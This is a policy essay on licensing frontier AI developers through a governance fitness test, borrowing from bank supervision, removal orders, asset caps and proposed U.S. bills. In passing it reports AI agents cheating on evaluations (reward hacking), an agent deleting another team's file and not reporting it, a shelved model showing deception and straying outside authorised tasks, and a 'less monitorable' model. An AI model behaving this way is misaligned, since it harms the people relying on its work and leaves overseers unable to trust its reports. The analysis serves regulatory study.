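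The allegation most relevant to a fitness test concerns the investigation itself. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). These claims are unproven. A company facing a lawsuit is entitled to contest a subpoena, and its lawyers will usually tell it to say as little as possible. The number 80 also means little without a definition of loss of control, since it might include agents that tried a blocked website and gave up. But if a court found that OpenAI had hidden incidents from the state, an authority would have better grounds to doubt the company's fitness than anything in the five disputes over voluntary commitments provides.

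Good behaviour after an incident needs the same scrutiny. In August OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might also hold back competitors. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and, as Blumenthal noted, disclosed that the model was "less monitorable". The disclosure was candid, but the release may still have been unwise, and an authority should record the two judgments separately.

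### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

If a company can lose its licence for breaking voluntary safety commitments, its lawyers will advise it to make fewer. Suppose one developer makes ten commitments and keeps eight, while a competitor makes two and keeps both. An authority that looked at the share of commitments kept would rate the competitor higher, at 100% against 80%, even though the first developer kept four times as many. SB 53 already gives developers an incentive to make fewer commitments.

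An authority should give more weight to candour and repetition than to the breach itself. For a developer that kept eight of its ten commitments, the two failures should count little against it if it reported them promptly and fixed their causes, but heavily if it hid them or failed in the same way the next year. Anthropic's admission that it had finished some evaluations three days late should not count against it, though the same delay should if an inspector had discovered it. Under this rule, a company can protect itself by telling the truth, without having to promise less.

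That does not fully solve the problem, because a company that monitors its models badly will have fewer failures to disclose. The authority could partly correct for this by asking who found each failure. If outsiders keep finding failures that a developer's own staff missed, as Hugging Face may have done with OpenAI, the developer's short list of incidents should count against it.

A legal minimum would also help. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set standards for every developer's framework and that the level of protection never fall from one review to the next. Developers could no longer gain by leaving out a required safeguard, and each would have to name an officer responsible for its framework. They would still have a reason to promise nothing beyond the minimum, but the regulator could weaken that incentive by giving credit for additional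 commitments they had kept. The regulator would also have to know enough to set the minimum sensibly.

Developers must also be able to revise their commitments, since a safeguard that made sense in 2023 may be useless now. An authority could allow amendments if the developer gives notice and reasons, and if the old commitment still applies to any model already in training. Under these conditions, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

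## Judging governance without evaluation results

The break-in at Hugging Face revealed what OpenAI's models could do and how its managers had set up the test. A licence based on management should depend on the managers' conduct, but officials will often find it hard to judge that conduct separately from the models' capabilities, because so much of a frontier developer's management consists of testing models and reacting to the results. The authority therefore has to decide how far to rely on evaluation results, and what it would lose by ignoring them.

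### What each kind of evidence can settle

Officials can gather some evidence about a developer's governance without testing its models. They can find out who holds the developer's votes, whether a director lied on a form, whether the head of security has enough staff, and what happened to an employee who complained. These facts cover most of a bank's fit-and-proper test. Officials could collect them from a new company that had not yet trained a model.

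Other evidence concerns how a company handles its tests. Examiners can check when staff set the pass mark, whether they tested the version that the company later released, and who read the results before approving the release. They can do this without judging how dangerous the model is. A company that lowers its standard a week after a model misses it has a governance problem even if the model is harmless. The Future of Life Institute made a criticism of this kind when it found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a release decision.

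Only evaluation results can show whether a safeguard works, or whether a model has an ability that calls for tighter security. But they are a poor guide to a company's character, because an honest company can get a terrible result, and is more likely to get one if its staff look hard for problems.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records, CVs, reporting lines, staff complaints | Who controls the company; whether its leaders have lied, have conflicts of interest or punish dissent | Whether its precautions are strong enough |
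| Test plans, approval logs, minutes of release decisions | Whether bad news reaches people who can act on it, and what they do | Whether the tests looked for the right dangers |
| Evaluation results | Whether a particular model is dangerous and its safeguards work | Whether managers are honest and would act on a warning |

### The case for leaving results out

Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them. A licence that a developer can lose over a bad result creates the same disincentive. The authority could make testing compulsory, but the developer's staff would still choose how hard to try. Testers often have to give a model good tools, extra time and several attempts to find out what it can do, a process researchers call elicitation. A half-hearted effort produces a reassuring result, which an outsider may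 not be able to distinguish from that of a safe model. If the licence depended on the quality of management instead, a worrying discovery could count in the developer's favour if staff reported it and managers acted on it.

Tests also change faster than organisations do. Two public rankings of model safety appeared on December 1, 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for harmful abilities, covers 17 benchmarks, including measures of how easily people can get help with biological weapons and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. A licence condition written in November could not have named either ranking, but an official could have asked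 at any time in the past five years who has the power to stop a release.

Even when researchers measure a single behaviour, the result depends on how they test for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and checked how often they cheated. Stricter instructions cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the models cheated more after a warning. Under a licence limit of 20%, the average model would have failed with the original instructions and passed with the strictest ones.

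Cheating also makes other results less trustworthy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. Results can therefore overstate a model's abilities as well as miss them.

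Finally, most results come from the company under examination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine an insider who secretly takes over the process a developer uses to detect worrying behaviour in its models. Every later result might then be meaningless, even if it looked excellent. Officials need some reason to trust the organisation before they can learn much from its test results, which is an argument for judging governance first.

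### The case against

Officials cannot say whether a developer's controls are adequate until they know something about how dangerous its model is. Suppose a developer employs 20 security staff and requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. Those controls would be generous for a model that writes passable marketing copy, but might be negligent for Anthropic's Mythos, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

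The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, reflects this view by having licensed verifiers judge a developer's governance by whether it keeps catastrophic risk acceptable. Verifiers can lose their licences over models that fall short, so few would approve a company's governance while ignoring its test results. Congress could at least make the verifiers' reports clearer by requiring a separate finding on governance, with its own reasons.

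Banking also offers some support for the objection. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners accurately criticized its board but paid too little attention to the bonds that ruined it. An AI company's directors could likewise meet often and prepare well but focus on the wrong danger.

The objection is right about the adequacy of controls, but it is weak on matters such as honesty, conflicts of interest or retaliation against staff. The authority can decide whether a developer's chief executive misled it without measuring the developer's model.

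Regulators can also judge adequacy without using the applicant's own results. Nuclear regulators make every plant plan for a standard set of accidents, even if that plant has never come close to one. An AI authority could similarly assume that any model trained at the frontier can find serious software flaws, since published tests of several companies' models support this. It would then ask whether the applicant's security could stop someone from stealing such a model. A developer would gain nothing by avoiding tests, because the assumption would apply anyway.

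Under this approach, a developer with an unusually harmless model would pay for protection it did not need. If the authority let the developer prove the model harmless, somebody else would have to run the tests, because the developer would have a reason to test gently. The list of assumed hazards would also go out of date whenever models gained an unlisted ability. Still, the approach separates general knowledge of what frontier models can do, which a governance review needs, from one company's scores, which it can mostly do without.

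### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on September 28, citing a Wall Street Journal article that said the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

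Before then, an examiner could have established that a committee of OpenAI's board had the authority to delay a release, but not whether anyone at OpenAI would hold back a nearly finished flagship product. The failed test forced managers to decide whether to delay the release, and they left a record of their decision. This is good evidence for the view that governance cannot be judged apart from results, because without the bad result there would have been no decision to examine.

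An examiner could still learn most of what matters without seeing the score, from the company's standard, the date staff wrote it, and the messages arguing for and against release. The episode would count strongly in OpenAI's favour if the company had set the standard months earlier and Jain's team could enforce it over commercial objections. It would count for less if managers had chosen the standard after seeing the result, or already knew that a better model was almost ready.

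That last possibility is worth checking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving its predecessor may have lost the company only a few weeks of sales. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, and releasing a deceptive model three months later would have been unusually damaging. It said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which is at least consistent with a lasting change.

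The authority could not wait for every developer to have a similar failure. A company whose models had always passed might have excellent managers or undemanding tests. The authority could find out by telling one or two senior people, sending a fictitious bad result through the company's normal channels, and seeing who received it and what they proposed to do. Staff would probably act more boldly in a drill than when a real launch was at stake, but a message that never reached the risk officer would reveal a serious fault.

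### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

If companies with good governance usually also had good test results, the authority would lose little by leaving the results out. The Future of Life Institute's latest index allows a rough check of this, because it grades companies in six domains, some of which depend more on test results than others. Current Harms depends on them most directly, since four of its nine indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Risk Assessment mostly concerns how thoroughly a company tests, so it is closer to evidence about how the company handles risk.

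The table shows the index recalculated without these domains. The Future of Life Institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so each recalculated score is the average of the remaining grades, converted to points on the institute's scale (a B is worth 3.0 and a C+ 2.3).

| Company | Published score | All six letters | Without Current Harms | Without Current Harms or Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
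| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.58 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.85 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The top four companies keep their order. xAI overtakes Z.ai when both domains are removed, and overtakes Alibaba Cloud too when only Current Harms is removed. Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai even when all six letter grades are counted, so that change comes from rounding. The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter, which is why every average in the second column of figures is lower than the published score. Allowing for that, Anthropic would still be first and Meta fourth without the two domains, but OpenAI and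 Google DeepMind could conceivably swap places, and the gap between xAI and Z.ai is too small to rank them reliably.

An authority should not rely much on this stability. The same panel graded all the domains, and reviewers who admired a company's governance may have judged its test results more favorably. Bank examiners' management ratings and overall ratings overlap in a similar way. The remaining domains also cover much besides governance, such as technical research and disclosure.

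A narrower comparison, between the grades for Governance and Accountability and those for Current Harms, gives a correlation of about 0.77. That is high, but it depends partly on the companies at the extremes. Z.ai got an F for governance and a C− for current harms, while Meta got a D+ and a D−. Officials using governance grades to predict which of the two would do better on current harms would have wrongly chosen Meta.

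### Governance grades and cheating rates

Gray Swan's figures are a more independent comparison because the company did not rely on the institute's panel. Its test measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by taking a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

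The table sets some of those rates beside the governance grades that four American developers received in July.

| Developer | Governance grade | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
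| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

When the companies are ranked by their best models, the order nearly matches the governance order, with only Anthropic and OpenAI swapped. But four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those would match the governance order at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six. A correlation across four companies would have to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Testing more models from the same companies would not help much, because each company would still have only one governance grade.

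A single grade for a whole company can mislead, as Google's results show. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and more often than Grok 4.7. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions. Training methods, model size and age might explain such differences better than anything about the board. An authority that wanted to use the results would also have to decide which model represents the company.

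The authority could instead use the 62.8% as a reason to ask whether anyone at Google measured cheating before releasing Gemini 3.8 Flash and, if so, who saw the figure and decided that it was acceptable. A good answer might be that Google sells the model for simple tasks that give an agent little opportunity to cheat. If nobody had measured cheating, the authority would have found a governance weakness that was not apparent from the institute's C−.

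The ranking also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs on the British institute's cybersecurity tasks, while two Anthropic models cheated in 7.8% and 9.1%. This reverses the order in Gray Swan's results, although the British tests involved older models and OpenAI may have improved. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan benchmark, which measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

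The margins of error are also wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be fairly close to that of OpenAI's best model. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. None of this suggests the figures are wrong, but a regulator should repeat the test before using the results against one of OpenAI's competitors.

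### How much a second check would help

Nobody knows how accurate a governance review of an AI developer would be. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 are unfit, and a reasonably good review catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the others. It therefore flags 14 unfit companies and 16 fit ones. If the authority refused a licence to every flagged company, 53% of its refusals would be wrong.

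If the authority added an equally accurate check based on separate evidence, such as tests of the company's models, it could flag a company only when it fails both checks, or when it fails either one.

| Rule for flagging a company | Unfit companies flagged, of 20 | Fit companies flagged, of 80 | Share of flagged companies that are unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the governance review | 14 | 16 | 47% |
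| Fails both checks | 9.8 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Fails at least one check | 18.2 | 28.8 | 39% |

Requiring two failures makes a refusal much easier to defend, but it catches only 49% of the unfit companies. If the authority licensed ten developers and two were unfit, it would miss both about a quarter of the time. Acting on either failure catches 91% of the unfit companies but also flags more than a third of the fit ones. That error rate would be acceptable for opening an investigation but too high for refusing a licence, so the authority could reasonably investigate after either failure and expect more than one kind of evidence before refusing.

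The improvement from 47% to 75% depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. Suppose both teams read the same safety framework, and half of the 16 fit companies that the first team wrongly flagged also fail the second check. If the number of unfit companies caught stayed the same, only 55% of the companies flagged by both teams would be unfit. Two outside ratings based on the same published documents would have this problem.

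Test results are attractive as a second check because they come from different evidence, but the assumption that they would identify unfit managers 70% of the time is probably too high. A well-run company can produce a bad model and then shelve it, as OpenAI did. A sounder second check would also consider the company's response, and fail a developer only if its model did badly and its managers ignored or hid the result. That would probably flag fewer fit companies, though it would miss careless companies whose models happened to do well.

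### Assessors inside the companies

Judging how a company responds to its tests requires records that developers rarely publish. Two developers have recently given outsiders internal access. One of them, Anthropic, announced on October 15, 2026, that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

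OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could give an authority much of the evidence it needs about how companies handle tests. An assessor could confirm that staff set the pass mark before testing began and that the company released the same version they tested, and the authority would not have to see the score. Because METR works at both companies, it could also notice when one skips a step that the other treats as routine, and could say so if its confidentiality terms allow.

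Bank examiners, however, have more independence and authority than these assessors. A bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate the scope of their work, and the examiners can demand corrections. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter a great deal if an assessor found a problem the week before a launch. An assessor who relies on a developer's goodwill for access may also soften a report to keep that access, even if the work is unpaid.

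A licence could correct some of these problems without replacing the assessors. It could require them to send unredacted reports to the authority and the company at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require of licensed verifiers. It could also forbid a developer to end or narrow an assessor's access without the authority's consent, so that the developer could not drop an assessor for writing a critical report.

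## Responding when a licensee fails the test

When an assessor or examiner finds a problem with a developer's management, the authority has to choose a response. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of powers but still acted slowly, so a licence should also specify in advance what happens when a company misses a deadline.

### From a deadline to revocation

| Response | Finding that would justify it | How it could go wrong |
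|---|---|---|
| Correction with a deadline | A fault that staff can fix and that endangers nobody in the meantime, such as missing minutes of release decisions | The company writes a plan, asks for more time and changes little |
| Licence condition | A weakness that will last for months, such as a vacancy for head of security | Conditions pile up until nobody checks them |
| Removal of a named person | Dishonesty or repeated disregard of warnings by someone with real authority | The company gives up a subordinate and keeps the practice |
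| Limit on growth | Weak controls across the company, or a serious fault still open after its deadline | The developer grows in a way the limit does not count |
| Suspension | Controls too weak for the present scale of work, such as no record of who has copied a model's weights | Customers lose a service overnight, so officials hesitate |
| Revocation | Repeated deception by owners or leaders whom nobody can replace | Officials never use it, or the models end up in worse hands |

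Officials need not work through these measures in order of severity. A chief executive who lies to the authority should face removal at once, and exposed model weights may call for suspension the same day.

For slower problems, American bank law links management ratings to formal orders. If a bank does not correct the fault behind a poor rating, its regulator may treat the failure as an unsafe practice, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. The regulator then has grounds for an order but can still decide to wait. An AI licence could instead impose a growth limit the day after a missed deadline, unless the head of the authority signed a waiver giving reasons.

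### Removing and banning individuals

The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, explains how the agency can remove someone from a bank and ban them from the industry. It has to prove misconduct, a harmful or improper effect, and culpability:

- Misconduct means breaking a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, engaging in an unsafe practice, or breaching a fiduciary duty.
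- The effect can be actual or probable damage to the bank, actual or possible harm to depositors' interests, or a gain for the person responsible.
- Culpability means personal dishonesty, or "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety. The manual compares this disregard to recklessness.

Suppose a developer's head of security lets researchers copy model weights to their own laptops, which breaks a condition of the licence. Two auditors warn him and he does nothing, but nobody steals the weights. The breach is misconduct, and the ignored warnings are good evidence of culpability. The effect is harder to prove because no harm occurred. Possible harm to depositors would be enough under bank law, so possible harm to the public should be enough under an AI law.

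A case for banning an executive would probably fail if nobody had warned him and he only knew too little about security. The European Central Bank can remove a director who has become unsuitable, even if the director has broken no rule. An AI authority would need the power to do both. It could withdraw its approval of an incompetent executive, who could still work elsewhere in the industry, and ban only people who had been dishonest or reckless.

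The FDIC has to show at a hearing that its charges are more likely true than not. A contested order normally takes effect after 30 days, which gives the person time to go to court. In extreme cases the agency can suspend someone before the hearing. It can also bring a case up to six years after the person has left the bank. Under the manual, staff should look at what a person did and knew, because a title alone is weak evidence.

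A ban covers every insured bank and also stops the person from voting for a bank's directors. An AI law should copy the voting rule, since a founder who lost the chief executive post but kept most of the votes could otherwise choose a loyal successor.

For a few offences, the FDIC does not have to prove effect or culpability. For example, it can remove a director who knew that a colleague had criminally laundered money and did nothing. The AI equivalent might be an executive who learns that staff have hidden an incident from the authority and does not report it.

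These bans have no fixed term. A banned person can ask the regulator to end the ban or to allow one job at one bank. They must show that they are fit, that they would not endanger the bank and that their return would not damage public confidence. Arguing that the original order was wrong is not enough.

Bans are too slow to deal with an emergency, as the Jes Staley case showed. They also do little to fix bad incentives, because the next executive may have the same bonus scheme.

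### The cap on Wells Fargo

In the 2010s, Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank's parent company not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. That was about $1.95 trillion in assets, according to Particle.news' *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, and officials measured its size as an average over two quarters so a busy week would not break the limit. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year, according to a press release cited in a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

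According to Wells Fargo (2025), the bank had to make its board more effective and improve how it managed compliance and operational risk to get the cap lifted. An outside firm then had to review the work. The order called for that review by the end of September 2018, but the cap lasted more than seven years, until June 3, 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) also made its own assessment before lifting it.

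The rest of the order stayed in force for another nine months. To end it, the bank had to complete a second outside review and show that its improvements had made risk management effective. The Federal Reserve (2026) terminated the order on March 5. An AI authority could copy this two-stage release, which lets a company grow again while officials check that its improvements last.

The Federal Reserve did not estimate what the cap cost the bank. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 4% a year and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, it lost roughly $20 billion in profits over the seven years. If it would have grown by 2%, it lost about $10 billion. Neither figure includes what the bank spent on repairs. When the cap ended, the bank gave each of its 215,000 full-time employees $2,000, or $430 million in all, which suggests that its managers had strongly wanted the cap lifted.

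Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the asset cap unprecedented, so there are no similar cases to compare it with. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited the bank's improvement to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). But other regulators were also pressing the bank, and it might have improved without a cap. The cap also did not keep the bank out of trouble. The Democrats' letter lists later penalties, including a $35 million fine over its treatment of investment clients, although some of these concerned conduct from before 2018.

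The cap also limited useful lending. When the pandemic struck in 2020, the Federal Reserve had to exempt emergency loans to small businesses.

### Freezing a developer's growth

An AI authority could limit the computing power a developer uses for training, its release of new models, or both. The authority would have to write its own rules for reporting training compute, whereas banks already report their total assets every quarter under settled accounting rules.

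Officials would need to know the number and type of chips a developer owns or rents, how many hours they run and what they run. The total computing power counted should include experiments, failed runs, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to hide because the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work looks the same as answering customers. Officials could compare the developer's figures with cloud providers' bills, but they would also need job records to see what each chip was doing.

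Even an accurate count would not stop a developer from making better models with the same computing power. Ball estimated that efficiency improves by about 400% a year. The table assumes that a given amount of computing power achieves four times as much each year.

| Time since the freeze began | Effective training under a fixed cap | Cap needed to prevent any growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1× | 100% of the original |
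| 6 months | 2× | 50% |
| 1 year | 4× | 25% |
| 2 years | 16× | 6% |

If that rate continued, a fixed cap that lasted as long as Wells Fargo's would eventually allow about 26,000 times the original effective training. The authority could lower the cap every quarter, but it would have to estimate how fast one company's secret methods were improving. It could instead limit what the models can do, but the sanction would then depend on evaluation results.

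A developer could also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or move work to an affiliate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on audits and licensed verifiers, an emergency order against a model would also bind the developer's affiliates. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would not necessarily cover a new model that the developer trained from scratch by a cheaper method.

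A freeze on new models avoids the efficiency problem because it applies no matter how efficiently the developer trained them. When the freeze begins, the authority could record a digital fingerprint of every model in use, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later check that the models in use still match their fingerprints. The freeze should also cover internal use, since a developer could otherwise use a new model for its own research and gain most of the benefit without releasing it.

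Some changes should still go ahead during the freeze. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw needs to fix it within days, so the authority would need staff who could approve safety updates quickly and recognise when an upgrade was being presented as a safety update. The developer could finish several models during the freeze and release them all on the day it ended. A limit on training would reduce that backlog, which is a good reason to combine the two measures.

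Officials should be able to check whether a developer has met the condition for lifting the freeze. For a developer that had lost track of its weights, the authority might require 90 days of complete copying records and an outside test in which all 20 attempts to make an unauthorised copy failed. Speed matters much more than in banking, because an AI developer frozen for even one year might never catch up, whereas Wells Fargo was still one of the largest American banks after seven years under an asset cap. The authority should therefore review a freeze at least every 90 days, but the developer should have to prove that it has repaired the control.

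The FRONTIER Act has useful time limits for suspensions. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days or a week after the Commerce Department decided the company's challenge, whichever came first. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. But the department could issue these orders only for an imminent catastrophic risk. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes another House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A freeze for bad governance would need its own legal basis.

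### When there are only a few licensees

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Inspecting so few companies is manageable, but revoking a license is difficult because hospitals, banks and government offices that had built their systems on the developer's models would have to switch to a rival, which might not have enough chips to serve them.

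Prosecutors have faced this problem in auditing, where few firms can replace a large one that fails. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing the investigation of Enron, and its collapse left four large accounting firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors took $456 million and agreed not to pursue the criminal charge if the firm kept to the terms of their agreement. Many observers thought they were reluctant to reduce four firms to three.

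A developer can make the same calculation. Suppose revocation would cost it $100 billion, but its executives put the chance at one in a thousand. The expected loss is $100 million. If they see a 50% chance of a three-month freeze that would cost $3 billion, the expected loss from the freeze is $1.5 billion. The freeze is then the stronger deterrent, even though it would cost the company less, because the executives think it is much more likely to happen.

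Closing a developer would not remove its models. The weights are files that a buyer or a departing employee could copy, and the researchers could take what they know to a competitor. According to MeriTalk, the "corporate death penalty" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act means forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. An AI developer's assets include its weights, and before the bill was introduced, Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Senator Sanders's office had not said what would happen to a dissolved company's assets.

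Banking suggests a more gradual approach. Under *12 U.S.C. 1818* (VictimLaw, 2018), regulators can end a bank's deposit insurance against its will, but existing deposits stay insured for at least six months. The largest American banks must also file plans for their own closure. An AI authority could require each developer to plan how its customers would move and who would take custody of the weights. It could also license training models and serving customers separately. Officials could then revoke the right to train new models while an administrator kept the existing ones running, which would be a much more credible threat.

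### What the fines amount to

New York's fine and those in the FRONTIER Act are penalties for particular breaches of the law, not for unfitness. A developer with a dishonest chief executive would owe no fine if it filed accurate papers and obeyed the other rules. The table compares a full year of daily fines with the revenue and spending of a company just large enough to be covered by the law. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds cover 36 months, so the table uses a third of each threshold.

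| Breach and company size | Fine per day | Year's fines as share of revenue | Year's fines as share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: missing or uncorrected false filing | $1,000 | 0.07% | No spending threshold |
| FRONTIER Act: missing or false registration or unpaid fee, large developer | $10,000 | 22% | 1.1% |
| The same, very large developer | $10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| FRONTIER Act: most other breaches, very large developer | Up to $1 million | 22% | 11% |
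| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order, very large developer | Up to $10 million | 219% | 110% |

The fine in the New York State Senate text is tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer at the state's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every minute. Because filing costs so little, the fine may still be enough to make a company that forgot to file do so, but it would not persuade a company to name an owner it badly wanted to hide.

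For a large developer, the fine is 22% of revenue but only about 1% of spending. Spending is the better comparison, because a company with such low revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years is relying on investors' money. The penalty could also exceed the registration fine, because the bill allows up to $1 million a day for any violation of the section that contains the registration rule. A court might decide, however, that the specific $10,000 figure applies instead.

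The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no revenue or spending threshold and relies on other kinds of penalty, including the ten-year industry bans for individuals that Wilkins reported. A company can absorb a fine, but a ban falls on the executive personally. Ten years is most of a career in a field this young, so officials might hesitate to impose a ban for anything short of deliberate defiance. In its manual, the FDIC tells staff to consider whether a case against a junior employee is worth bringing. An AI authority should take the same care, because an engineer who fears a ten-year ban for a mistake has a strong reason not to report it.
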